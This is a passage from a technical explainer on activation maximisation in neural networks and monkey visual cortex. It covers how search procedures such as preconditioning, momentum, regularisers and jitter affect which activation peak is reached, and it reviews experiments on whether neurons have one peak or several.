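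The landscapes also contain random noise, so the rule holds beyond the simplest case, given enough data. Several searches ran at once, with their inputs kept perpendicular to one another. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions and three hidden patterns of strengths 3, 2 and 1, the searches found all three, and where they started influenced which pattern each one found. When the strengths were 2, 1 and 0.1, the noise hid the weakest pattern.

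The search reliably finds the strongest pattern first only if that pattern is much stronger than the others. *Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions for multi-spiked tensor PCA* (2024), by the same three researchers, gives a condition under which the first search finds the strongest pattern, the second finds the second strongest, and so on. For cubes and positive starting amounts, its theorem guarantees this order with 90% probability if each pattern is about 145 times as strong as the next. That factor is probably larger than necessary. In the neuron with two patterns, a ratio of 6.3 would be enough for 90% of the starts with positive amounts of both.

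A small lead decides the outcome only if a pattern's percentage growth rate rises with the amount of it already present, as it does when the neuron cubes its responses. If the neuron squares them instead, the push towards a pattern is proportional to the amount present, so each pattern grows at a percentage rate that depends only on its weight. The pattern with the largest weight then eventually overtakes the others from almost any start.

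### Starting between two facets

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on a real image classifier in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, to see whether an ascent that starts halfway between two facets produces a mixture or only one of them. For one class at a time, they sorted about 1,300 training photographs into ten groups and picked two photographs from different groups. They made eight intermediate images by fading one photograph into the other, then started an ascent from each of the ten images.

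For the "ostrich" output, one photograph showed ostrich heads against a blue sky and the other showed ostriches far away on a grassy plain. Each ascent produced one kind of scene or the other, never a hybrid. We would expect this if each facet had its own peak and the border between their basins lay somewhere along the fade. The ascents also redrew the birds completely and often added more, so they did more than touch up the starting photographs.

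For the "fishing reel" output, one photograph showed a fisherman against water and sky, yet the ascents from it and from its nearest neighbour in the series produced a close-up of a reel, a common facet of the class. The fisherman appeared only from the third image on, and Nguyen and colleagues did not know why. For "bell pepper", they started from photographs of a stuffed pepper and a cut-open one, and the ascents seemed to end at a whole pepper, which neither photograph showed.

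They offered three explanations for the peppers. Stuffed and whole peppers share colours and shiny skin, so the starting point may not have favoured stuffed peppers strongly enough. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. Or whole peppers may have a larger basin and steeper slopes because they are much more common.

The rule for cubed patterns shows how an ascent can end at a third facet. Suppose a photograph contains 0.5 of a stuffed-pepper pattern with weight 0.3, and 0.2 of a whole-pepper pattern with weight 1. Multiplying each amount by its weight gives 0.15 for the stuffed pepper and 0.20 for the whole pepper, so the ascent ends at the whole pepper, although the photograph contains less than half as much of that pattern.

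Some basins seem to be so large that the starting image hardly matters. For one neuron in a late hidden layer, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck led to the same yellow dog. Ascent on the "ostrich" output produced ostriches even when it started from an average of images that showed mostly wild dogs, cows and giraffes.

The experiment supports the existence of separate basins but does not prove it. Nguyen and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and did not test whether each ascent had reached a peak. They also smoothed and shifted the image during the search, which can change the peaks.

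### What moves the borders between basins

Two researchers can study the same neuron from the same starting input and still reach different peaks, because a peak's basin depends on the search procedure as well as on the landscape.

Preconditioning can change which peak an ascent reaches. The search follows $M \nabla a$ instead of the gradient $\nabla a$, where $M$ is a matrix that makes it move faster in some directions than in others. If $M$ doesn't cancel any direction, $M \nabla a$ is zero only where $\nabla a$ is zero, so with the same limits on the input, the peaks stay where they were. *Feature Visualization* describes the effect as stretching and shrinking the basins of attraction.

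Suppose a preconditioner doubles the speed of movement towards $v$ in the neuron with two peaks. An ascent from a faint random start then ends at $u$ only if $u \cdot x$ is more than about 1.6 times $v \cdot x$. The share of starts that lead to $u$ falls from 52% to about 45%, so most now lead to the lower peak, although the heights are still 1 and 0.8.

Olah and colleagues use the Fourier transform to describe the image as a sum of waves, then rescale the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. Natural images contain more energy in coarse waves than in fine ones, so this rescaling leads the search to make larger changes to coarse structure. The resulting pictures are better and develop faster.

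Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the preconditioner only sped up the search or led it to different peaks. Ordinary ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests it was slowly moving toward a better result. But when they removed all regularisers, the preconditioned search still produced less high-frequency noise than ordinary ascent. Both explanations could be true, since an unfinished search can also be heading for a different peak.

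Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, also changes which starting points lead to which peak. *Metastable transitions in inertial Langevin systems* (2018) models a particle sliding through a landscape with three valleys. With strong friction, the particle settles in the nearest valley below its starting point, but with weak friction it has enough speed to pass through that valley and over a low barrier into the next.

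Asenjo and colleagues measured how much such choices matter for three atoms whose energy has four minima. They started several standard optimisers from the same 170,607 arrangements and compared the results with steepest descent in small steps:

| Search procedure | Starts that ended at a different minimum |
|---|---|
| FIRE, which uses momentum, small maximum step | 3.7% |
| FIRE, maximum step five times as large | 11.2% |
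| L-BFGS, which also estimates curvature, various settings | 6.4% to 16.8% |
| Conjugate gradient, which also uses the previous direction | 22.9% |
| BFGS, which builds a fuller estimate of curvature | 23.5% |

The disagreement grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024) simulated soft discs packed tightly in a square. Above about 64 discs, or 126 dimensions, the fast optimisers FIRE and L-BFGS practically never reached the same minimum as accurate steepest descent. Plain gradient descent with a fixed step-size setting also failed above 128 discs. The fast optimisers reached slightly lower energies on average, so ending in a different basin didn't mean finding a worse solution.

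*Basin-volume distributions in monodisperse particle packings* (2026) compared FIRE with steepest descent for 13 and 67 particles in three dimensions. The two methods could reach different minima from the same start, but the distribution of basin sizes was nearly identical.

It would be wrong to apply these percentages to neurons, because packed particles have an enormous number of minima and nobody has shown that a typical neuron has nearly as many peaks. But image searches also rarely use plain ascent. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimiser that adds momentum and continually rescales each coordinate by the recent size of its gradient. Such a search may reach a different peak from the one steepest ascent would reach from the same starting image.

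Step size has its own effect near a sharp peak. If the activation close to the peak is $h - \tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the peak and $c$ its curvature, one step changes the distance to

$$d_{\text{new}} = (1 - \epsilon c)\,d.$$

With $c = 10$ and a step size of 0.3, a distance of 0.01 from the peak becomes −0.02, then 0.04, and the search jumps back and forth until it leaves. The same happens with any step size above $2/c$. *Special Properties of Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (2022) proves a version of this result for functions with many minima, though the proof doesn't rule out the search returning later. In the paper's experiments, large steps also led neural networks to different end points in training.

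### What changes the peaks themselves

A regulariser changes the function that the search climbs, so it can move, lower or remove peaks. For example, if $u$ is a pattern of fine stripes and the researcher subtracts a penalty of $0.3\,(u \cdot x)^2$, the peak at $u$ drops from 1 to 0.7, below the peak at $v$.

The penalty affects the basins even more strongly. It pushes $p$, the amount of $u$ in the image, down at a rate of $0.6p$, while the neuron's response pushes it up at $3p^2$. The upward push is larger only when $p$ exceeds 0.2, but a random image starts with $p$ at about 0.0026. An ascent from ordinary noise therefore cannot reach the peak at $u$, even though the peak still exists.

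An image generator limits the search to images it can produce. In a method surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues, the generator $G$ makes an image with about 154,600 entries from a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The search stops when no small change to the code raises the activation $a(G(h))$, though a change to the pixels that the generator can't make might still raise it. A generator can therefore create peaks that the neuron's own landscape doesn't have, and hide others. The pictures from this method varied little and resembled the nine real images that excited the neuron most.

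Searching in Fourier space can also change the peaks, depending on what the researcher holds fixed. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) searched for images that excite models of neurons in the monkey visual cortex. For neurons in area V4, they fixed the strength of every wave at its average over 10,000 photographs and let the search change only the waves' positions. This constraint excludes most images, whereas Olah and colleagues' preconditioner leaves every image reachable.

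A researcher can also start with a strong regulariser and relax it during the search. Nguyen and colleagues found that blurring led to better local maxima, with more overall structure, and that gradually reducing the blur kept the final picture sharp. In a related method, they began with heavy smoothing and large steps, which produced a blurry milk can in the middle of the image. They then reduced both so that the search would sharpen this can instead of drawing more. The regulariser determined the basin early in the search, though it was much weaker by the end.

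### Weak bumps, noise and jitter

The climb to a strong peak may be bumpy, and plain ascent with very small steps stops at the first bump, however low it is. Suppose that along one direction the activation is

$$a(d) = d + 0.01 \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi d}{0.05}\right),$$

a steady slope with tiny ripples 0.05 apart. The ripples' own slope reaches −1.26 in places, enough to cancel the steady slope of 1, so every ripple has a small peak. A step longer than a ripple can jump over it. Averaging the activation over random shifts of about 0.01 also works. It reduces the ripples' steepest slope to 0.57, and all the small peaks disappear.

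Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, show that a search with noisy gradients behaves much like a search on a smoothed version of the function. It doesn't get stuck at a narrow peak if the slopes in the surrounding region point towards a better one on average. The step size and the noise determine how large that region is. A "strong" peak is therefore one that remains after averaging over the region, so whether a peak is strong depends on the search as well as on the neuron.

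Too much smoothing can also remove the best peak. *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients* (2022) tested noisy descent on $x^2 + 10x\sin x$. With the sign flipped, this function has two highest peaks of about 25, near −4.7 and 4.7, and a low peak of 0 at zero. Over 1,000 runs, plain descent usually stopped at poor solutions, which the noisy version escaped. But very strong smoothing leaves only the $x^2$ part, whose optimum is at zero, where the flipped function has only its low peak.

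Jitter smooths an activation landscape by averaging over small shifts of the image. At each step, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Franke and colleagues averaged the gradients from four slightly shifted copies at every step, partly to "avoid local minima".

Shifting the image by a few pixels during the search should remove a peak that depends on stripes falling on exact pixels, because the shift destroys the response. It is much less likely to move the search from one facet to another. A cat's face still looks like a cat's face after such a shift, and a car still looks like a car, so if both excite a neuron, both peaks remain.

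Random noise has a different limitation. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020) found that networks in training escape from sharp minima exponentially faster than from flat ones, but that noise comes from training on random batches of data, which activation maximisation doesn't use. When the noise was equally strong in all directions, like noise added to an image, sharpness affected the speed of escape much less, though the strength of the noise still had an exponential effect on it.

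In an image, such noise is also spread over a huge number of directions. Suppose an ascent has reached $v$ and we add independent noise to every entry. To change the amount of $u$ by a typical 0.01, the noise needs a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry, which gives it a total norm of 3.9 over 150,528 entries. The image has a norm of 1, so the noise would overwhelm the image long before it supplied enough of $u$ to cross the border between the basins. Early in the ascent, the leading pattern may be ahead by only 0.0002. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per entry can then reverse the order, which has much the same effect as a new random start.

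## How many peaks have been found in real neurons

Nobody has counted all the peaks of a neuron in a trained network or in a brain. Researchers have instead run searches from different starting inputs and compared the end points, or looked for a path between two end points along which the activation stays high. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues found what looked like a single peak per neuron. Later experiments found several separate peaks in one neuron, and then another group found paths that connect very different images of the same class. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from differences in which inputs each group searched and how high the activation had to stay for two peaks to count as connected.

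### Nine starts, one pattern

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues studied networks with three hidden layers, trained without labels on either 2.5 million distorted digits or 100,000 small patches of natural images. For each neuron they examined in the second and third layers, they ran gradient ascent from nine random images and kept the result with the highest activation. They also showed all nine results for some third-layer neurons. Most of these runs produced roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were similar.

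They wrote that a neuron's response "appears to be unimodal" (to have one peak), "or at least that the maximum is found reliably". This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer neuron is a highly non-convex function of the input. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or neurons in these particular networks tend to have one dominant peak. They also showed each neuron's pattern to the other neurons and found that it mostly excited its own neuron, so the runs didn't agree merely because some pictures excite every neuron.

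The choice of starting images was one of two features of the design that made agreement more likely. Each pixel was a random number between 0 and 1, so all the starting images were fairly bright. The product of two such pixels from different images averages 0.25, while the square of one pixel averages 0.33. The cosine of the angle between two starting images is therefore about 0.75, which gives an angle of about 41 degrees. If the pixel values had been spread evenly around zero, the angle would have been about 90 degrees. The nine starts thus came from one small part of the sphere, and all of them were closer to patterns whose entries add up to a large positive number than to other patterns.

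The other is the type of neuron. These networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is almost straight in its middle range, instead of the ReLU. For a neuron in the second layer, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial x} = \sum_k v_k \, s_k (1 - s_k)\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the list of weights of the $k$th first-layer neuron, $s_k$ its output and $v_k$ the weight of its connection to the second-layer neuron. The factor $s_k(1-s_k)$ is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, and still 0.21 when the output is 0.3 or 0.7. As long as the first-layer neurons stay in this range, the gradient points in nearly the same direction everywhere. The neuron then behaves much like the linear neuron $u \cdot x$, which has one peak. Modern networks made of ReLUs have no such middle range.

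Nine runs can also miss a peak with a small basin. The result is good evidence for one dominant pattern per neuron in these small networks, but weak evidence about larger ones.

### Ten starts, different pictures

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, got a different result with a larger network and another kind of search. They designed their method for neurons in a living brain, where nobody can compute a gradient. In each round, an image generator turns 20 codes into pictures, the neuron's response to each picture is its score, and a genetic algorithm uses the scores to propose the next 20 codes. After 500 rounds, the search has tested 10,000 pictures.

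Researchers tested the method on artificial networks, where they could compare its pictures with more than 1.4 million photographs. It found very strong inputs. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" output, the best photograph had an activation of 40.6, and the search reached 72.4.

Xiao and Kreiman then repeated the search for each unit, starting from 10 different random sets of codes. The final activations typically differed by less than 10%, but the pictures were visibly different. Either several peaks of similar height or a single ridge could produce this pattern.

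In four layers of CaffeNet, they took pairs of final pictures for the same unit and blended their codes in small steps. The blends excited the units much more than most photographs did, but activation was lower halfway between the two pictures than at either end, particularly in the two latest layers. They suggested that the strongly activating pictures may form separate groups, or may form one connected group that is curved, so that a straight line between two members leaves it.

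The complex cell with equal weights, whose best inputs form a level circle of height 1, shows how a curved shape causes a dip. The straight line from $g_1$ to $g_2$ cuts across the inside of that circle. Its midpoint is $(g_1 + g_2)/2$, where the activation is

$$0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5.$$

So the activation drops by half between two inputs that lie on a perfectly level ridge.

Part of this drop comes from contrast, because the midpoint has a norm of only 0.71. Lower contrast may also have contributed to the dip in the experiment. Wang and Ponce, who used the same type of generator, report that the length of a code mainly controls the contrast of the picture. The code halfway between two perpendicular codes of equal length is 29% shorter than either, so its picture probably has lower contrast. But lower contrast should weaken the response in every layer, so it probably doesn't fully explain why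 the dip was clearest in the late layers.

### Following a level set

A better test allows the path to be curved. Wang and Ponce tried this in 2022 on an adversarially trained version of the image classifier ResNet-50. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to faint changes made to an image to mislead it.

They first found one peak for a unit, the picture $I^*$. Then they searched a level set, the pictures with one chosen activation $c$, for those that looked as different from $I^*$ as possible. The search varied the generator's code $z$ to minimise

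$$\big|a(G(z)) - c\big| + \beta\, D\big(G(z), I^*\big).$$

The first term keeps the activation near $c$. In the second, $D$ measures how different two pictures look, based on the internal responses of another network. Setting $\beta = -5$ rewards difference, and $\beta = 5$ rewards similarity.

They ran this search in two ways. A local search started at the peak and moved away from it, while a global search started from a random code. They reasoned that if the level set is one connected piece, a local search can reach every part of it, so both searches should get equally far from $I^*$. If the level set has several pieces, the local search is stuck on the piece around the first peak, while the global search can land on a more distant one. They tested 60 units in each of six layers, with 11 activation levels, five search conditions and 40 repeats, for a total of 792,000 runs.

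In every layer, the global searches ended farther from the first peak than the local searches did. The distance was 1.53 and 1.62 times as great in two middle blocks of the network, and the ratio was larger in later layers. Wang and Ponce concluded that units generally have several peaks that are not connected by a ridge of the same height. They described the peaks in middle layers as better connected, by "mountain ridges", and those in late layers as isolated.

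They also measured the shape of individual peaks. At the same activation, they compared the pictures most and least different from the one at the peak that a local search could find. Near the end of the network, the ratio of the largest difference to the smallest was only 1.77, so the activation fell at a similar rate in all directions, as on a round hill. In middle layers the ratio was much larger, so some changes to the picture lowered the activation quickly and others hardly at all.

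This is the strongest evidence for separate peaks, but it depends on the assumption, stated by Wang and Ponce, that a local search can explore a whole connected set. This assumption can fail because a local search can stop at a bend in a winding ridge. Similarly, someone following a winding road to get as far from home as possible would stop where it bends back towards home, even if it later leads farther away, because every step from there brings them closer to home. A ratio above 1 may therefore come from bends in a connected ridge as well as from gaps between peaks.

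The "mountain ridges" are also a matter of degree. A ratio of 1.5 is closer to 1 than the ratios in late layers, but still well above 1. Wang and Ponce did not trace any ridge from one peak to another.

The exact ratios depend on how one measures the difference between images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) examined how far an image can change while a unit keeps its activation, and the results varied with the representation used to measure the change.

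### Maps from monkey cortex

Recordings from a living brain are too short for thousands of searches per neuron, so researchers have mapped small parts of the landscape instead. In *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream*, Wang and Ponce (2022) recorded from three stages of the monkey visual system, from early to late: the primary visual cortex, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex.

For each recording site, an evolutionary search first found a picture that made the neurons fire strongly. The codes of the pictures along the way trace a path through a 4,096-dimensional space. The researchers took the sphere spanned by the three directions in which this path varied most. They showed the monkey 101 pictures from a regular grid on half of that sphere, with the preferred picture at the centre. The responses form a two-dimensional map of how strongly the neurons fired across the grid.

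Most of the maps show one peak. In *Charting the Landscape of Ventral Stream Neural Code on Generative Image Manifolds*, Wang (2023) fitted 110 of them with a smooth function that can have one peak or two. The function explained a median of 72% of the variation, although noise in the recordings limited any model to about 88%. Of the 96 maps that it fitted well, most had a single peak "within the measured domain".

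In their paper on level sets, Wang and Ponce cut 90 such maps at 21 heights and counted the pieces at each height. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of vision, more often had one sharp, isolated hill, while neurons in the primary visual cortex, an early stage, more often had irregular maps with several hills. Maps from later stages tended to remain a single hill down to a lower height, with a correlation of −0.57 between stage and height. The same procedure gave a similar trend in 38,012 units of the artificial network.

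The late units look single-peaked on these maps, although searches in the same network found that they have several peaks, and especially isolated ones. The two results are compatible because a map covers only two dimensions out of thousands and goes through a peak that the search has already found.

Suppose a neuron cubes its responses to 1,001 perpendicular patterns, all with the same weight and each through a ReLU. It has 1,001 equally high peaks. We take a slice through one of them, the pattern $u$, and two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. An input on this slice typically contains at most

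$$\sqrt{2/4096} \approx 0.022$$

of any other pattern, and the cube of that is about 0.00001. All the other thousand patterns together add less than 0.02 to the activation anywhere on the slice. The map therefore shows one smooth hill of height 1 at $u$, and the thousand other peaks are invisible.

The slices in the experiments followed the path of the search, so they were not random. That path led to the peak at the centre, but nothing in the procedure steered the slice through a second one. Narrow peaks are especially easy to miss, and the hills on the maps were sharpest in the late stages.

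A slice can also show too many peaks. A spherical slice that contains $g_1$ and two unrelated patterns crosses the complex cell's ring at only two points, $g_1$ and $-g_1$, so the ring appears as two separate hills with zero activation between them. Since complex cells are common in the primary visual cortex, some of the irregular maps found there may come from slices that cross the same ridge more than once.

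Even the number of pieces in a level set can be misleading on such a small map. A ring-shaped ridge is one piece, but its level set consists of two loops, one along the inner edge and one along the outer edge. With more dimensions, a path can usually lead around the ridge from one edge to the other, so the two loops belong to one connected set.

### Paths between images of one class

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the idea of separate peaks. They started from a finding about training called mode connectivity. Training the same network several times produces different sets of weights, but it is often possible to move from one set to another along a path on which the network performs well throughout. Vrabel and colleagues kept the weights fixed and looked for such paths between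 inputs.

They measured the loss, which is

$$L(x) = -\ln p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the class in question. A loss of 0.001 corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. They call an input a mode if its loss is below a small threshold.

The procedure works as follows for two photographs of a jackfruit, A and C:

1. Fade A into C in 1,000 steps and find the blend with the highest loss, B.
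2. Change B by gradient descent until its loss is low. The search may only move at right angles to the line from A to C, and penalties keep the new image B′ close to B and free of high-frequency noise.
3. Fade A into B′ and B′ into C, and check the loss along both parts.
4. If the loss is still too high somewhere, repeat the procedure on that part.

For photographs, a single correction brought the loss below 0.001 along the whole path. B′ looked almost the same as B, and the largest change to any pixel was 1 to 5% of the image's brightest pixel value.

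The method also worked for less natural inputs. Vrabel and colleagues made two synthetic images for the class "golf ball", one that partly resembled a golf ball and one that contained only high-frequency patterns. They connected these with one correction. They needed more corrections to connect a photograph of a golf ball with an adversarial image, a picture of a revolver that they had altered until the network classified it as a golf ball. They eventually found a path in every case they tried.

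To see how large the barriers are before any correction, they measured the loss along straight lines between 5,000 pairs of images, five for each of the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. They did this once for pairs of photographs and once for pairs of a photograph and an adversarial image:

| Pair | Highest loss on the line, median (mean) | Rise above the worse end, median (mean) |
|---|---|---|
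| Two photographs of the same class | 1.79 (2.27) | 0.47 (1.00) |
| Photograph and adversarial image | 5.99 (5.82) | 5.30 (5.19) |

For the worst blend of two photographs, the right class typically still had a probability of 17%, which was 63% of its probability for the lower-scoring photograph. For the worst blend of a photograph and an adversarial image, that probability was only 0.25%.

These numbers support connectivity less than the individual examples do, partly because the photographs were harder. The worse endpoint had an average loss of 1.27, which is the difference between the two means in the first row. Many of these photographs were therefore not modes under the threshold of 0.001. The table covers only straight lines, so it does not show how many of the 5,000 pairs a corrected path would connect.

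The conference version, *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues, 2025), has the same barrier statistics and adds several networks. These include vision transformers, a more recent type of image network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. A standard transformer behaved like the older networks. In more recent transformers with extensive pretraining, even the best photographs had a loss of about 0.05, above the threshold. Vrabel and colleagues could connect these too in a few trials, but the paths typically needed three or more straight segments. They didn't test other kinds of data, and text would require changes to the method because it consists of separate tokens.

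### Why high dimensions help paths to exist

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that such paths depend more on the number of dimensions than on what a network has learned. They also found one in an untrained network, after two rounds of correction. Their argument comes from percolation theory, which physicists developed to study how fluids seep through porous material.

Divide the input space into tiny cubes, and call a cube open if the network's output inside it is close enough to the output we want. Two inputs are connected if a chain of neighbouring open cubes leads from one to the other. Suppose that each cube is open with probability $p$, independently of its neighbours, and that the space has $d$ dimensions. The share $P$ of open cubes that belong to one giant connected cluster then satisfies, approximately,

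$$P = 1 - e^{-d\,p\,P}.$$

A colour image has 150,528 entries, so if one cube in a thousand is open, $d\,p$ is about 150 and practically all open cubes belong to the same cluster. A blocked path can almost always go around the obstacle because there are so many directions.

The equation has a solution above zero only if $d\,p$ is greater than 1, so the argument applies only when more than about one cube in 150,528 is open. Inputs near a neuron's peak are usually much rarer than that. As we raise the activation a cube needs to count as open, $p$ eventually falls below this limit and the giant cluster disappears.

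Vrabel and colleagues present their result as a conjecture because the cubes are not independent. They expect the dependence to make connections more likely, because neighbouring inputs tend to have similar outputs. The linear neuron $u \cdot x$ is an extreme example. Inputs with an activation above 0.5 are extremely rare on a sphere with so many dimensions, yet all of them lie in one connected cap around $u$. So percolation gives a reason to expect connections at moderate activations, but we can't use it to determine whether the highest peaks are separate.

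### The height at which peaks connect

The four main experiments differ in what they searched and what they measured:

| Experiment | Inputs | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | all pixels, fixed norm | activation | mostly one pattern from nine starts |
| Xiao and Kreiman | pictures from a generator | activation | different pictures, with a dip between them |
| Wang and Ponce, level sets | pictures from a generator | activation at 11 levels | separate peaks, more isolated in late layers |
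| Vrabel and colleagues | all pixels | loss for a class | low-loss paths between all tested modes |

The choice between activation and loss matters a great deal, because the loss is nearly flat once the network is confident. We can see this with the neuron that cubes its responses to $u$ and $v$, which has peaks of height 1 and 0.8 and a saddle of height 0.62 between them. Let it be one of 1,000 class outputs, multiply its activation by 25 to get a realistic score, and suppose that the other 999 scores stay at zero. The loss is then

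$$L(x) = \ln\!\big(1 + 999\, e^{-25\,a(x)}\big).$$

The score is 25 at the higher peak, 20 at the lower peak and 15.6 at the saddle between them. The loss at these three points is about 0.00000001, 0.000002 and 0.00016. The loss stays far below the threshold of 0.001 along the whole path, so the two peaks are connected by the criterion of Vrabel and colleagues, even though they are separate strict peaks.

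In the picture of falling water, the loss threshold corresponds to a water level of 0.55 for this neuron. The two peaks are on the same island at that level, but on separate islands at 70% of the maximum activation. Peaks connected by a path above one threshold can therefore be separate at a higher one, so the findings of Vrabel and colleagues and of Wang and Ponce can both be true of the same unit.

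The goldfish unit's activation was 40.6 for the best photograph and 72.4 for the optimised picture. The network is probably almost certain that both show a goldfish, so the loss would barely differ between them. Activation could therefore fall by nearly half along a path between two optimised pictures while the loss stayed very low, provided that the scores of other classes also stayed low.

The loss can also stay low along a path while the score for "jackfruit" falls, because the scores for "lemon" and "orange" fall too. Vrabel and colleagues studied only class outputs, and neurons in hidden layers have no such loss.

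### All pixels or a generator's pictures

Two peaks may be connected in one set of inputs and separate in another, even at the same height. Vrabel and colleagues corrected their blends so faintly that people could hardly see the changes, and they compare the procedure to producing adversarial examples by gradient descent. Such a path shows that a faint pattern can make the network classify a blend of two jackfruit photographs as jackfruit, but not that the network has learned to recognise everything between the two pictures.

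An image generator can produce few of these faint patterns, so a search limited to its pictures can find a gap even where a path exists through the space of all possible images. Wang and Ponce also used a network trained to be less sensitive to such patterns, which probably makes these paths harder to find. A decisive test would be to take two pictures optimised for the same unit, look for a path between them both in pixels and in the generator's codes, and record the raw activation along each path.

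Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, show how much the set of allowed pictures affects the result of a search. They ran two searches at the same time for the same recording site, one with a generator that produces mostly textures and the other with a generator that produces realistic objects. They kept 154 such pairs from two monkeys.

In one example from the inferior temporal cortex, the search among textures ended at a brown curved surface, while the search among objects ended at a bird-like creature on grass. The neurons fired about equally strongly for both, which was typical of that area. Where both searches succeeded, the final responses to textures and to objects each averaged 82% of the highest response in the session. In V4, the averages were 90% for textures and 78% for objects. In the primary visual cortex, all ten searches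 among textures succeeded and none of the ten among objects did.

The brown surface and the bird may be two separate peaks, or the neurons may be responding to one small feature that both pictures contain, such as the curve of the bird's neck. To find out, the researchers estimated which parts of each picture were most closely related to the firing. These parts matched better between pictures from the same site than between pictures from different sites, with a median correlation of 0.13 against 0.004. Pictures from the same site were also slightly more similar in content, at 0.414 against 0.397 on a scale based on an image network.

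Wang and Ponce favour the shared-feature explanation. The differences support it, but they are small, and some neurons may well respond to unrelated things. If a shared curve is responsible, the rest of the picture hardly affects the response, and both pictures could lie on one broad ridge. One could then gradually replace the grass and the bird's body without losing the response, as long as the curve remained. The researchers didn't look for such a path.

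The restarts that Bladon and Bent ran in 2026 on a model of the human brain also leave open whether there is more than one peak. Their searches for images that excite the fusiform face area reached different activations, and the final images looked even more different, though all of them resembled faces. Even two runs from the same starting image could end at different images, because the graphics processor rounds numbers slightly differently each time. Different final images therefore don't prove that the starting images lay in different basins. The fact that they all resembled faces doesn't prove that there is only one peak either, since two kinds of face could each have their own.

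Two final pictures may also differ simply because one or both searches stopped before reaching a peak. Wang and Ponce tested this in 55 further experiments. After a search among objects had ended, they changed the final picture step by step along 10 to 20 directions and measured the firing rate. If the search had reached a peak, the response should fall on both sides, giving a bell-shaped curve, whereas if it had stopped on a slope, the response should keep rising on one side, giving a ramp.

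Among the directions in which changing the picture clearly affected the response, 52% gave bell-shaped curves and 12% gave ramps when the search had raised the firing rate strongly. After weaker searches, 25% gave bell-shaped curves and 36% gave ramps. Many of the weaker searches had evidently stopped before reaching a maximum, so their final pictures can't be counted as peaks.

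## When a run stops and how many runs are enough

A search can end too early in two ways. It may stop on a slope before reaching any peak, as many of Wang and Ponce's weaker searches in monkeys did, or it may stop at a peak before anyone has looked for others. People call both early stopping, but more steps help only in the first case. Plain gradient ascent cannot leave a peak, so finding another one requires a new starting point.

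### Rules for ending a run

Most searches end when the gain in activation per step becomes small, when the gradient becomes small, or after a fixed number of steps. Erhan and colleagues name two of these rules, a small gain and a maximum number of updates. Cadena and colleagues ran each search until it converged or reached 1,000 steps.

The gain and the gradient measure nearly the same thing. With a small step size $\epsilon$, one step raises the activation by about

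$$\epsilon\,\|s(x)\|^2,$$

where $s(x)$ is the slope along the sphere of permitted inputs. The height of the activation doesn't appear in this formula, so neither rule can tell a local maximum from the global one. A fixed number of steps uses even less information.

A small gain can also mean that the climb has barely begun. For the neuron with peaks of height 1 at the pattern $u$ and 0.8 at the pattern $v$, suppose the starting image contains 0.0026 of $u$ and none of $v$, and the step size is 0.1. The first step raises the activation by about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, which is 0.2% of its starting value. A rule that ends the run when the activation rises by less than 1% per step would stop here, on what looks like a plateau, although further steps would lead to the peak at $u$.

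One can test whether a finished picture is a peak by changing it slightly in several directions, as Wang and Ponce did. But in an image with 150,528 entries, random changes can miss a direction that raises the activation. For the neuron that adds two ReLUs, ascent can stop at $u$ even though adding a little of $v$ would raise the activation. A random change of size $\theta$ typically contains only $0.0026\,\theta$ of $v$, so it gains at most that much, while it loses $\theta^2/2$ of the response to $u$. If $\theta$ is above about 0.005, the loss exceeds the gain and $u$ looks like a peak.

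Random jitter makes it harder to stop a run based on a small gain in activation per step, because the activation goes up and down as the image shifts. This is probably one reason visualization software usually runs for a fixed number of steps.

### The budgets that researchers use

The fixed numbers of steps vary widely. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) took 20 steps for each neuron or channel in networks that control simulated robot arms. Each step had a length of 0.1, so together they could move the picture by a distance of at most about 2. The networks see colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a random start with values between 0 and 1 has a norm of about 64. The gradient could therefore change the picture by only about 3% of its norm, although the blur that the researchers applied at every step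 changed it more. These runs probably ended well short of a peak.

Lucent, a widely used library for feature visualization, takes 512 steps by default, as the blog post *Note on Feature Visualization* shows. Olah and colleagues used 2,560, five times as many. Salesforce's *Feature visualization (PyTorch)*, a tutorial for its OmniXAI library, uses 300. The blog post also prints the core loop of MATLAB's tool, which computes the activation at every step but uses it only to report progress.

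When Xiao and Kreiman ran their 500 rounds on the "goldfish" unit, the activation rose quickly and levelled off at about round 300. The last 200 rounds added little, and their 4,000 pictures would have been enough for two thirds of another 300-round search. A levelled-off curve is good evidence that continuing the same run would gain little, but it doesn't show whether other peaks exist or how high they are.

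### What it costs to cover a layer

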